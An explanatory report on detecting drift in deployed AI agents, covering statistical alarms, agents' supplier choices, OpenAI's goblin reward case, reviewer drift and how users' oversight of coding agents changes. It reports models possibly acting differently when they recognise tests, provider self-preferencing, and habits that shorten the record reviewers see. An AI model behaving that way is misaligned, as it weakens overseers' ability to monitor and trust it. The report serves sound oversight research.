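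It is also hard to tell from two test dates when a change happened. *ChatLog* (2023) instead put the same questions to ChatGPT every day or every month. According to Chen and colleagues, most of the shifts it found on common benchmarks were below 5%.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. A probe set is probably easier to recognise than real work because it repeats the same wording and often uses tidy, invented projects. A developer who knows the probes may fix those cases without fixing the underlying fault. Keeping some probes private and building others from past customer requests reduces both risks. Comparing the results with a sample of real output can show whether the probes still predict what users get.

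### Measuring a change in choices

Many of an agent's choices have no right answer, so accuracy can't measure drift in them. An agent that buys office supplies might reasonably use any of three suppliers, and the organisation wants to know whether their shares have changed. The total variation distance adds up the changes in all the shares, ignoring their signs, and halves the sum:

TV = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|,

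where pᵢ is supplier i's old share and qᵢ its new one. If the shares move from 50/30/20 to 35/45/20, the changes are 15, 15 and 0 points, so the distance is 15 percentage points. In other words, at least 15% of purchases would have to switch supplier to turn the old shares into the new ones. Halving the sum avoids counting each switch twice, once for the supplier that loses the sale and once for the one that gains it.

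With 100 purchases in each period and no real change, chance alone produces an expected distance of about 8 points in this example. For the 15-point shift, a chi-squared test on 100 purchases per period gives a p-value of 0.06, just above the usual 5% threshold. With 200 per period, the p-value is 0.004. Both p-values assume that purchases are independent, but repeat orders are not independent.

*The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for repeatedly asking language models to recommend brands, lists several other measures that suit different questions. The Gini coefficient and Shannon entropy measure how concentrated the choices are, so neither changes if two suppliers swap places, as in a move from 50/30/20 to 30/50/20. The total variation distance for that move is 20 points. The Population Stability Index, which the paper describes as standard in industrial monitoring, multiplies each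 change in share by the logarithm of the ratio of the new share to the old, so it is much more sensitive to changes in small suppliers' shares. A rise from 1% to 5% adds about 21 times as much to the index as a rise from 50% to 54%.

All of these compare totals, so they miss switches that cancel out. If an agent used to buy paper from one firm and ink from another, and now does the reverse for the same sums, each firm's share of the spending stays the same. Comparing choices task by task, as with the *RADE* measure, would catch the switch as long as the team records the supplier.

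### Alarms, delay and false alarms

A team that takes a reading every week needs a rule for when to investigate. The oldest is the control chart, which comes from factory inspection. Suppose an agent makes 100 purchases a week and normally buys half of them from supplier A. The weekly share varies by chance, with a standard error of 5 percentage points. Under a control chart, the team investigates when a reading falls outside fixed limits, commonly set three standard errors either side of the normal share. Here, that means below 35% or above 65%.

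The control chart detects large jumps quickly but small ones slowly, because it tests each week separately. A cumulative-sum alarm adds up small deviations. To detect a fall, the team starts a running total at zero and each week adds the shortfall from 50%, minus an allowance of 2.5 points for ordinary variation. The total never goes below zero. If supplier A's share is 44%, 47%, 43% and 46% in four successive weeks, the total goes to 3.5, 4, 8.5 and 10. None of those weeks would trigger an alarm on the control chart, but the total is rising towards its own alarm threshold. The team uses a second total to detect a rise in the share.

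The table compares the rules for a lasting fall in supplier A's share from 50% to 45%, assuming normally distributed readings.

| Rule | Average weeks between false alarms | Average weeks to detect the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Control chart, limits at 35% and 65% | 370 | 44 |
| Control chart, limits at 40% and 60% | 22 | 6 |
| Cumulative sum, threshold 25 points | 465 | 10 |
| Cumulative sum, threshold 20 points | 168 | 8 |

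Narrower limits shorten the control chart's delay from 44 weeks to 6, but they cause a false alarm about every five months. The cumulative sum does much better on this small, lasting change. Its threshold still trades delay against false alarms, and *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) also considers the cost of the queries. More purchases or probes per week would shorten every delay in the table.

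These figures are for a single measure. A team that charts 100 independent measures with the wider limits should expect a false alarm about every four weeks.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tested an alarm on live services. The researchers sent a request every hour for more than four months to each of 189 endpoints (addresses through which software sends requests to a model). Each time, they requested a single token (a word or piece of a word) and recorded the probabilities the model assigned to the possible tokens. The alarm compared the latest 24 readings with the previous 24. It went off when the difference exceeded its recent average by at least 12 standard deviations and was also above a fixed minimum.

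Such a strict rule suits a study that collected more than 1.7 million responses, since a looser one might have produced many false alarms. The rule flagged 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints from 7 of the 10 providers. Two providers, Lambda and Nebius AI, told the researchers they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

An alarm of this kind mainly detects sudden replacements. It can miss slow drift, because the earlier window drifts along with the later one. A shift in token probabilities also does not establish that an agent's actions have changed in any way that matters, so a deployer might use the alarm as an inexpensive way to decide when to rerun the full probe set.

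Even a correct alarm doesn't identify the cause. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the cause may lie outside the model, for example in the requests or in feedback from users.

### What shopping agents choose

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, tested shopping agents in a simulated online shop. In each trial, an agent saw a page of eight products in two rows of four and chose one for "a typical person". The researchers shuffled the products between trials, which let them separate a preference for a product from a preference for its place on the page.

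Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview with Gemini 2.5 Flash while researchers were writing up tests of which products AI agents choose. They reran some of the tests on the same products. The most-chosen office lamp changed from Torchstar to Sunmory and the most-chosen toilet paper from Cottonelle to Angel Soft, while one Fitbit watch's share fell by about 25 percentage points. A model update could therefore lose a seller a quarter of the market even if the product, price and listing stayed the same. The effect of position also changed. Being in the top row had slightly lowered a product's odds of being chosen, multiplying them by 0.93, but with the new model it multiplied them by 1.8.

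An agent's choices can also drift while its model name stays the same. Allouah and colleagues ran the same experiment in early August and late September 2025. They found no statistically significant change for Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, being in the top row multiplied a product's odds of being chosen by about 1.4 in August and about 1.9 in September.

Sellers in a real shop would respond to the agent's preferences. When the researchers had another AI model rewrite one product's title to appeal to the shopping agent, the product's share rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the agent's model. Most individual rewrites had no significant effect, but a few raised the share by more than 20 points. An organisation that samples real purchases could therefore see its agent's choices change because sellers had adapted their listings to it.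 Rerunning the agent on old listings would show that the agent had not changed, although those listings would gradually become less like the ones in the real shop.

A change in shares doesn't show whether the user is worse off. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly by having 12 agent models search for products, hotels and academic papers from different sources (the sites or services the items came from). When an item from a preferred source met one requirement fewer than an item from a disfavoured source, the agents still chose the worse item about two-thirds of the time. When the worse item came from the disfavoured source, they almost never chose it. Relabelling an item with a preferred source also made agents choose it more often, so the preference was not just a response to better items. A deployer could rerun matched pairs like these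 after each update to learn whether a new preference is making the agent's choices worse.

### What coding agents choose

Software tools are another kind of supplier. In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) gave Anthropic's coding agent requests such as "add user authentication" in four new software projects, without naming a tool. They covered 20 kinds of tool, repeated the requests three times with each of three models, and reset the project after every request. In *What Fable Actually Chooses*, published that July, the same research group, Amplifying, put the same requests to two newer models. This work used a real agent on test projects, so no users were there to object to its choices.

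The newer models more often wrote the feature themselves instead of using an outside product. The table shows the share of choices that went to custom code. Caching means keeping a copy of data that a program often needs, and feature flags are switches that turn parts of a program on or off.

| Model | All categories | Caching | Feature flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 0% | 66% |
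| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.8% | 27% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.7% | 33% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.5% | 46% | 75% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 21.4% | 57% | 71% |

In caching, the total variation distance between the first and last models must be at least 57 points, however the shares of individual products changed. Amplifying reports that Prisma, a tool that connects programs to databases, fell from 79% of the choices in its category for JavaScript projects under Sonnet 4.5 to none under Opus 4.6.

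The percentages leave out responses with no identifiable choice, often because the agent had asked a question or requested permission. This could distort comparisons between models, since 86% of Sonnet 4.5's responses contained an identifiable choice, compared with 94% of Fable 5's. As a share of all 810 responses, though, the figure still rises from about 9.5% to 20%. The caching figure for Fable 5 is less reliable because it is based on only 28 choices. Claude also identified its own choices, and when Ong and Vikati reread 50 answers labelled as custom code, about 80% clearly were. Amplifying sells private benchmarks to tool vendors, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

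The increase in custom code could be sensible. A small new project with one server may not need a separate caching product, and Fable 5 often left a note naming the product to adopt later. But a company with rules about approved suppliers would want to know that an update had changed the default.

The agents may make different choices in an established project. *Precedent or Intent?* (2026) tested four coding agents on small conventions, such as how to name a data field. The agents chose the same default in 359 of 360 runs when the project contained no precedent, and followed the existing code in 359 of 360 runs when all of it did the opposite. This result may not fully carry over to choosing a supplier, which is a bigger decision than naming a field, but a probe set for an established company should still include copies of its own projects. The same caution applies to chat models, since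 *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026), a study of brand preference, acknowledges that results from short prompts can fail to predict realistic use.

An agent might also favour the company that built its model, and a count of purchases can't distinguish that from ordinary popularity. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared 10 models whose developers have ties to a family of cloud services with 3 models without such ties. For each task, the study subtracted the rate at which the independent models chose a service from the rate at which the affiliated model chose it. If a Google model chose Google's service in 60% of runs and the independent models did so in 45%, the difference would be 15 percentage points.

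In single answers, six of the ten affiliated models showed a statistically significant bias towards their developer's services, of up to 18.8 points. The bias reached 39.2 points when the models worked as agents on ten-file projects. Early choices also carried over in these projects. In the strongest case, after an agent had chosen its developer's service in the first file, that developer's services made up 90.3% of the choices in later files that didn't depend on the first choice. These laboratory tests were run at one time, so they don't show whether the bias is growing. Repeating them after each update would show this, and comparing the results with those of the independent models would help to separate a new bias from a general change in which services are popular.

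Working habits also change between versions. According to *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, use of a command that reads only selected lines of a file rose from 6.9% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 57.7% with Claude Opus 5. Use of a setting that shortens test reports rose from 22.7% to 99.8%. These habits may save time, but they also shorten the record of the agent's work, which might leave a reviewer with less information.

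### OpenAI's goblins

In all the tests so far, someone first decided what to look for. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a drift that users and staff noticed before any test detected it. It began in ChatGPT, a chat assistant, and later appeared in Codex, the company's coding agent.

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

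With GPT-5.4 the creatures became more common still, and OpenAI looked at where they appeared. ChatGPT offered several personalities, including one called "Nerdy", whose instructions asked for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". To compare its rate with everyone else's, divide each group's share of mentions by its share of responses:

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78.

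Nerdy responses thus contained, on average, about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as other responses. With a gap that large, a change in the mix of responses could easily be mistaken for drift. If Nerdy's share of responses had doubled to 5%, the overall rate of mentions would have risen by about two-thirds without any change in the model.

OpenAI therefore examined the training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers and a reward score determines which kinds it will give more often. Using Codex, the company compared answers to the same task with and without the creature words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it favoured the answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets examined. This was an unintended effect of rewarding playfulness.

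The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but as training went on, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without them. OpenAI attributes this to reusing some of the model's own answers as examples in later training, which made the model more likely to use the word after each round. A search of the training examples for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

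OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of the creatures became rarer in GPT-5.4. It also removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and mentions rose again even though that model never had a Nerdy setting. OpenAI then added an instruction to Codex to suppress them.

The investigation is strong evidence about the cause because the pattern in real use, the reward scores and the training samples all agree. However, OpenAI was investigating its own model, and outsiders cannot repeat the audit. A few mentions of goblins do little harm, but a reward could presumably teach a model to favour a brand of software in the same way, and users would be more likely to object to that.

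A list of suspicious words would not have helped much, since few people would have put "goblin" on it. A team could compare the frequency of every word before and after an update. With 10,000 words and limits of three standard errors, it should expect about 27 false alarms each time, so someone would still have to decide which changes matter. As with the flattering GPT-4o update, the people who found the behaviour odd provided information that the standard tests did not.

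### When the reviewers change

Organisations ask people to grade samples of real output for qualities that are harder to count than a word. The graders then become another source of drift. In the October working paper *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) studied Zara, an agent that conducts live video job interviews for the recruitment firm micro1. Reviewers scored 2,611 recordings from March to August 2026, in 14 batches about two weeks apart. Their checklist had nine parts, including delays, interruptions and the structure of the conversation.

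Reviewer A scored part or all of every batch. Reviewer B joined on 21 May and scored about half of each batch from then on. A third reviewer helped with one batch. On the same batches, B's scores averaged 0.79 standard deviations lower than A's. Batch alone explained only 1.4% of the variation in individual scores, but batch and reviewer together explained 16.2%.

A change of reviewers can hide an agent's progress. In an invented example, reviewer A gives the agent 80 points in May. The agent improves, and in June A gives it 85. But reviewer B, who is 10 points stricter, now scores half the recordings and gives them 75, so the average is still 80.

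Something very similar happened at micro1, where the raw average rose by only 0.13 standard deviations from 9 May to 10 August. After adjustment for the reviewers, the rise was 0.48. B's arrival had offset most of that rise in the raw average.

To adjust the scores, Zhang and Esposito treated each one as the sum of a batch effect, a reviewer effect and noise, and estimated these together by regression. Batches that both reviewers scored show how much stricter B is, and A's scores across all the batches show how the agent's performance changed. They then smoothed the batch estimates, giving more weight to the precise ones. By this estimate, the agent improved by 0.53 standard deviations over the whole period. Critical failures, such as sound and picture going out of sync, rose from 2.8% of interviews to a peak of 6.3% in May, then fell to 2.5%.

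A single correction for strictness would not have been enough, because B was 1.40 standard deviations harsher than A on delays but almost agreed with A about the structure of the conversation, and flagged fewer critical failures. The adjustment also assumes that each reviewer's standards stay the same. This was only roughly true, as the gap between the reviewers ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations across the nine shared batches. A's scores alone show a similar improvement, so the result doesn't depend on the adjustment. But if both reviewers had slowly become more lenient, no calculation on these scores could have revealed it. Support tickets offer some outside evidence, since those about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to those about technical issues.

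The agent's adjusted scores also changed between the firm's recorded releases, which were on 12 April, 16 July and 29 July. The largest single jump, 0.34 standard deviations, came between the batches of 21 May and 1 June. An unrecorded change of settings or an unannounced update by the supplier of the underlying model could explain it. The mix of candidates may also have changed, because software jobs grew from 17% to 27% of interviews between March and May. The data aren't enough to separate these explanations, so part of the measured improvement may be due to a change in the candidates rather than in the agent.

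Such movement limits how long an evaluation stays useful. Zhang and Esposito estimated that, apart from releases, scores moved with a standard deviation of 0.086 per week. If the movements are independent, their variances add up, so after s weeks the uncertainty is 0.086 × √s. It reaches 0.20, the size of the largest change around a release, when

s = (0.20 / 0.086)² ≈ 5.4 weeks.

Including the uncertainty in the last evaluation brings this to about five weeks. After that, the firm could no longer tell whether a change as large as the one from its biggest release had happened. The estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% interval from 1 to 21 weeks, because it comes from 14 batches and depends mostly on one jump in late May. Other firms would need their own estimates, and a firm with dated model versions and complete records might be able to wait longer.

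Reviewers also noticed a problem that their checklist missed. In a version under test before release, their average overall impression fell from 8.5 out of 10 to 3.9, while the checklist scores barely moved. Without the one open question the firm had kept on the form, the scores would have shown little sign of a problem.

Many organisations now use language models as graders, and replacing the grading model has the same effect as hiring a stricter reviewer. Before switching, a team can have the old and new graders score the same outputs, just as A and B scored the same batches. It can also keep a set of old outputs and have the current grader rescore them every round. Because those outputs stay the same, a change in their scores means the grader has drifted.

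## Usage logs: how supervision changes as users gain experience

Usage logs, the records a product keeps of each session, give some evidence of whether users check an agent's work, while probe sets and graded samples show only what the agent does. Logs can show which actions a user approved, when the user stopped the agent and what happened to its output afterwards. They cover every user and record behaviour rather than opinions, but they can't show whether someone read anything before clicking.

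### What each signal can mean

Each of the common signals has at least one explanation that has nothing to do with overreliance.

| Signal in the log | Why it might mean more reliance | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| More auto-approval | Users no longer look at each action | They check the finished work instead, or the default setting changed |
| Fewer interruptions | Users have stopped watching | The agent makes fewer mistakes, or the tasks are easier |
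| Shorter reviews | Users skim | They know the material better, or the output is clearer |
| Fewer edits to the output | Users accept whatever they get | The output is better, or users tell the agent to fix it |
| Fewer reversals of finished work | Nobody notices the errors | There are fewer errors |
| Longer unattended work | Users leave the agent alone | The tasks are bigger, or the agent is slower |

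A drop in interventions can therefore be good or bad news. *Wink* (2026) reports a live A/B test of a system that helps a coding agent recover from its own misbehaviour. Engineers who had the system intervened 4.2% less often per session. The paper treats this as an improvement, which is reasonable because the test had a control group and the agent's rate of failed tool calls also fell by 4.2%. If interventions fell by the same amount over three months with no control group, engineers might have stopped paying attention.

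Interruptions are also only a small part of what users do to correct an agent. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to public logging of their coding agents. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, where a turn runs from the user's message until the agent stops. They pushed back in some way in 45.7% of turns, often with a correction or a report that something had failed.

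The share of an agent's work that users keep is a poor measure of its quality. In the same data, users kept 65.0% of the agent's lines in sessions where it wrote more than 99% of the committed code, compared with 55.9% in sessions where both contributed. Baumann and colleagues note that this could reflect better output or less scrutiny. A security scan gives some support to less scrutiny, since the almost entirely agent-written code introduced about 3.2 times as many vulnerabilities per line as the jointly written code. But the two kinds of session may have involved different work, so the comparison doesn't prove that users checked the agent's code less carefully.

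Some supervision happens before the agent acts. Developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) described planning the work with the agent and listing actions it may not take. Someone who has done both and then turns on auto-approve may have more control than someone who approves each action individually.

### Anthropic's study of Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is the main log study of how supervision changes as users gain experience. It used millions of interactions from Claude Code and the public API, through which other organisations build agents on Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic can follow Claude Code sessions from start to finish. The API covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic could study only single tool calls there because it has no reliable way to link them into sessions.

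Among Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions used full auto-approve. By 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Interruptions rose too, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced ones.

Anthropic attributes both increases to a change in how users supervise the agent, although one suggests less supervision and the other more. New users approve each action before it happens, so they rarely need to stop the agent midway. Experienced users let it run and step in when something goes wrong. The company concludes that experienced users are not necessarily giving up oversight, and that the rise in interruptions indicates "some form of active monitoring".

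It also gives other possible explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default, so part of the rise in auto-approval may come from people who always wanted the agent to act more independently and eventually found the setting. Software is unusually easy to test before release, so the pattern may not hold for agents that do legal or financial work.

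The interruption rate per turn also depends on how much the agent does in a turn. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a follow-up covering about 400,000 sessions, found that a typical prompt set off about 5 actions when the user seemed a novice at the task and about 12 when the user seemed an expert. Suppose new and long-standing users differ in the same way. Over 100 turns, new users would then interrupt 5 times in 500 actions, or once per 100 actions, and long-standing users 9 times in 1,200, or 0.75 times per 100. Interruptions per action would fall by a quarter even though interruptions per turn nearly doubled. This is only an illustration, because expertise at a task is not the same as tenure, but it shows that the published increase doesn't establish that people watch each action more closely.

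Only some interruptions are corrections. When Claude sorted 500,000 interruptions by cause, it found that users were supplying missing technical context or correcting the agent in 32% of them. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had already received enough help. If the mix is the same at every level of experience, long-standing users step in to correct or inform the agent in about 3 turns out of 100.

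Anthropic also measured how long Claude Code works before it stops. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. From mid-January the figure declined somewhat. Baumann and colleagues found a 99.9th percentile of almost an hour in their sample.

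These figures describe one turn in a thousand and are little help in judging whether anyone was watching. A user might follow a 45-minute turn closely or leave it unattended. Turn length could also change without any change in supervision, since a faster model would shorten turns and more ambitious tasks would lengthen them.

Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The company regards fewer interventions by its staff and more interruptions by its customers as healthy signs. Both interpretations may be right, since the measures differ and the staff figures come with a success rate. But Claude judged which sessions had succeeded, and a session may look more successful than it was if the user stops objecting.

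On the API, 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% for the most complex. Approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and complex tasks may also come from more experienced users. Both percentages are probably too high, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible, which lowers the likely harm from an error.

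Anthropic lists further limits. The data come from one company's models over a few months, and privacy rules prevented staff from checking Claude's classifications against the underlying conversations. Long workflows contribute many tool calls, so they are overrepresented in the API sample. A customer may also have people review an agent's work later, which Anthropic would not see.

### When the average changes and nobody's habits do

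A composition effect could produce several of these trends. Suppose new users auto-approve 20% of their sessions and veterans 40%, and everyone has the same number of sessions. If half the users are new, the average is 30%. If the product then becomes popular and new users make up 80% of the total, the average falls to

0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 40% = 24%.

A dashboard would show users becoming more cautious, although none of them had changed.

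When cautious users leave, the average auto-approval rate can rise even if nobody has become less careful. Suppose 80 cautious users auto-approve 10% of their sessions and 20 confident users auto-approve 60%, for an average of 20%. If 60 of the cautious users leave, 20 of each kind remain and the average rises to 35%.

The second effect could explain some or all of the rise in auto-approval among more experienced Claude Code users. The curve covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it 152 days later, on 18 February 2026. Anyone who reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have favoured auto-approve from the start, while more cautious users left or used the product less. Comparing the heavy users' first 50 sessions with their later ones would test this. If their auto-approval rate was already 40% in those first sessions,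 experience did not cause the rise.

New users could also explain some of the decline in the longest turns, as Anthropic suggests, because the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February. Suppose the new users contribute as many turns as the existing users, but none longer than half an hour. If one in 1,000 of the existing users' turns still exceeds 45 minutes, only one in 2,000 of all turns does. The 99.9th percentile therefore falls below 45 minutes, even though the existing users' turns are as long as before.

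An analyst can separate the two causes. If group i makes up a share sᵢ of sessions and auto-approves at a rate rᵢ, and a prime marks the later period, the change in the average is

Σ (s′ᵢ − sᵢ)·rᵢ + Σ s′ᵢ·(r′ᵢ − rᵢ).

The first sum is the effect of the changing mix of users, and the second is the effect of their changing habits. In the earlier example of the popular product, new users grow from 50% to 80% of the total. If their auto-approve rate also rises from 20% to 25%, and the veterans' rate from 40% to 50%, the change in mix lowers the average by 6 points and the change in habits raises it by 6. The average on the dashboard stays at 30%, even though both groups auto-approve a quarter more often than before.

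The calculation works only for groups the analyst separates. Splitting users by tenure won't reveal a shift from hobby projects to paid work, which is another explanation Anthropic offers for the shorter turns. The work can change quickly. In Anthropic's June follow-up, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026. Following the same people on similar tasks is safer, although it leaves out everyone who quit.

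### Later figures, and a new default

The June follow-up examined who makes the decisions and did not update the approval and interruption rates. By Claude's classification, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. This fits the idea that users supervise the agent's direction more than its individual steps.

In August, Anthropic published new approval figures in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users approved 97% of the requests for permission to act, but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval.

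A perfect reviewer would approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic accepts that most requests are probably routine but thinks many users approve requests by reflex, a problem that its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. The high rejection rate for plans shows that users do object to some things. Plans arrive less often than requests to run commands and concern what the user wants, so they probably get more attention.

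These figures also make the baseline of the February comparison less reliable. If many new users were approving actions without reading them, they were checking less than their low rate of auto-approval suggested. Users who later switched on auto-approve might then have given up very little oversight.

Measuring only the use of auto-approve also misses some of the actions that users let through without review. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let the agent run certain commands without asking, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Most of these rules permit programming languages such as Python, which in practice lets the agent run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission requests altogether. A log that records only whether a session used full auto-approve would count many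 users who have written these rules as approving each action.

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode", in which a classifier rather than the user reviews each action and blocks those it considers dangerous, the default for new sessions on several plans. Users who had set their own default kept it. Because most people leave defaults alone, auto-approval rates from before and after the change aren't comparable. If auto-approval jumped from 30% to 80% of sessions that week, the jump would reflect Anthropic's decision rather than users' trust in the agent. The risk also changes, since an action that the user doesn't review still has to pass an automatic check. Analysts could continue the series by separately counting sessions where users approve actions, sessions where only the classifier does, and sessions where neither does.

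### Two readings of the same pattern

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) are much less optimistic about supervision than Anthropic is. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, they argue that using agents erodes the abilities people need to supervise them.

One argument is that an agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than a person can follow while trying to get a job done. Users therefore fall back on quick judgements, such as treating fluent text as accurate or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. They also do less of the underlying work themselves, so they get less practice at the skills needed to spot mistakes. Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983, arguing that the more a system can do, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.

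They add that the decline may reinforce itself. Developers often train and evaluate agents on signs of user approval. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour agents that write smoother summaries, which users are even more likely to approve without thinking. A similar dependence on approval led to the flattering GPT-4o update, though that case involved a chat assistant and not tired supervisors.

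One objection is that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes several steps while the user tries to keep up. They also think agents are improving too fast for users' habits to settle. These are reasons to expect adaptation to be harder, but they don't show that people fail to adapt.

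The evidence is also indirect. This position paper relies largely on research into older automation, studies of AI help with tasks such as essay writing, and developers' own accounts of losing focus. These sources make the erosion plausible for people who supervise coding agents, but they do not establish its rate.

The paper does propose signs that a deployer could look for in its logs:

- Reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or do not get longer when the agent's work becomes more complex.
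- Users disagree with the agent less often as time passes or as the work gets harder.
- Users stop asking for more information when the stakes rise.

A fall in review time alone is the weakest of these signs, because a reviewer who knows a project well reads faster. Comparing review times for easy and hard changes is more informative. Experience should make someone quicker at both, but a careful reviewer would still spend longer on a change to the payment system than on a corrected spelling. If the two start to take the same time, the reviewer is probably no longer checking the hard changes carefully.

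Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that these measurements have drawbacks. Timing reviews is workplace surveillance, and an employer could use the results to judge staff. Reviewers who know they are being timed can also inflate their recorded times by leaving the window open while they do something else.

Anthropic's claim and the critics' claim are partly compatible. Users might watch the agent more actively than the critics fear and still catch fewer of its mistakes than they used to. Averages could also hide two kinds of user. If half of experienced users interrupted 18% of turns and the other half never interrupted, the average would be the same 9%. *From Watching to Steering* (2026), a study of a tool for following a coding agent's work, found that some participants frequently inspected the record of the agent's steps while others mainly cared about the result.

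### Data that could decide between them

The important measure is how often users step in when the agent is making a mistake. The overall interruption rate can't show this, as the following invented example illustrates, with all figures per 1,000 turns.

| | New users | Experienced users, if as alert as before | Experienced users, if less alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns with an error | 50 | 100 | 200 |
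| Errors that led to an interruption | 30 (60%) | 60 (60%) | 60 (30%) |
| Interruptions for other reasons | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| All interruptions | 50 | 90 | 90 |
| Errors with no interruption | 20 | 40 | 140 |

In both scenarios the interruption rate rises from 5% to 9%, as it did in Claude Code. In the first, experienced users give the agent harder work and stop it just as reliably when it errs. In the second, the work is harder still and they miss most of the errors. Telling the two scenarios apart requires finding the errors independently, for example by having engineers grade a random sample of turns without knowing how experienced the user was. Graders would also need to check what happened after the turn, since a user who doesn't interrupt may still find the error when testing the result.

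Anthropic's reading would gain support if the same users, on tasks of similar difficulty, kept catching the same share of errors as they moved to auto-approve. The support would be stronger if their interruptions clustered around mistakes and risky actions. If the critics are right, users should catch a smaller share of errors as they gain experience, especially of errors that cause no visible failure.

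*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes a laboratory study designed to collect this kind of data. Participants supervised coding agents while researchers recorded what the participants did, where they looked, how engaged they felt and whether the resulting code was correct. Some failures were silent, to test whether people would start checking unprompted, and others made the need for human judgement explicit. Both this study and Anthropic's test of how often reviewers catch dangerous commands have a known right answer, which ordinary logs lack.

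Even a falling catch rate would not fully establish that users had become less able to find errors. They may have decided that looking isn't worth the time. Asking them to review the work carefully can distinguish the two, because only users who have lost skill would do worse than before. The remedies differ, since a well-timed prompt might restore attention but would not restore lost knowledge.

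### Checking at a company that doubled its output

At work, someone besides the user often checks what an agent produces. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied this second check, in which programmers review each other's code, using 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) by 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests merged (accepted into the product) per engineer within a year. The developers used two coding tools, Cursor and later mainly Claude Code.

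Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To check whether a change in the mix of developers explained the rise, He and colleagues looked at the 246 developers who were active throughout, and found that their output rose to 2.3 times its earlier level. AI may not account for all of the increase. By comparing developers with colleagues in the same month, the researchers estimated that AI use was associated with an increase to about 1.5 times, though this is somewhat uncertain because developers chose when and how much to use the tools.

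The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

Combining these shares with the growth in volume gives a rough picture of what happened to every 100 pull requests' worth of work.

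| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

People commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, so the total amount of reviewing did not fall, but the number of pull requests that no colleague reviewed grew ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

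Like a click on "approve", a silent approval is ambiguous, because the reviewer may have read carefully and found nothing wrong. Still, the pattern partly matches the first of Mitchell and colleagues' warning signs, since comments became rarer while the company continued to merge most of what it received, although the merge rate fell from 91% to 85%.

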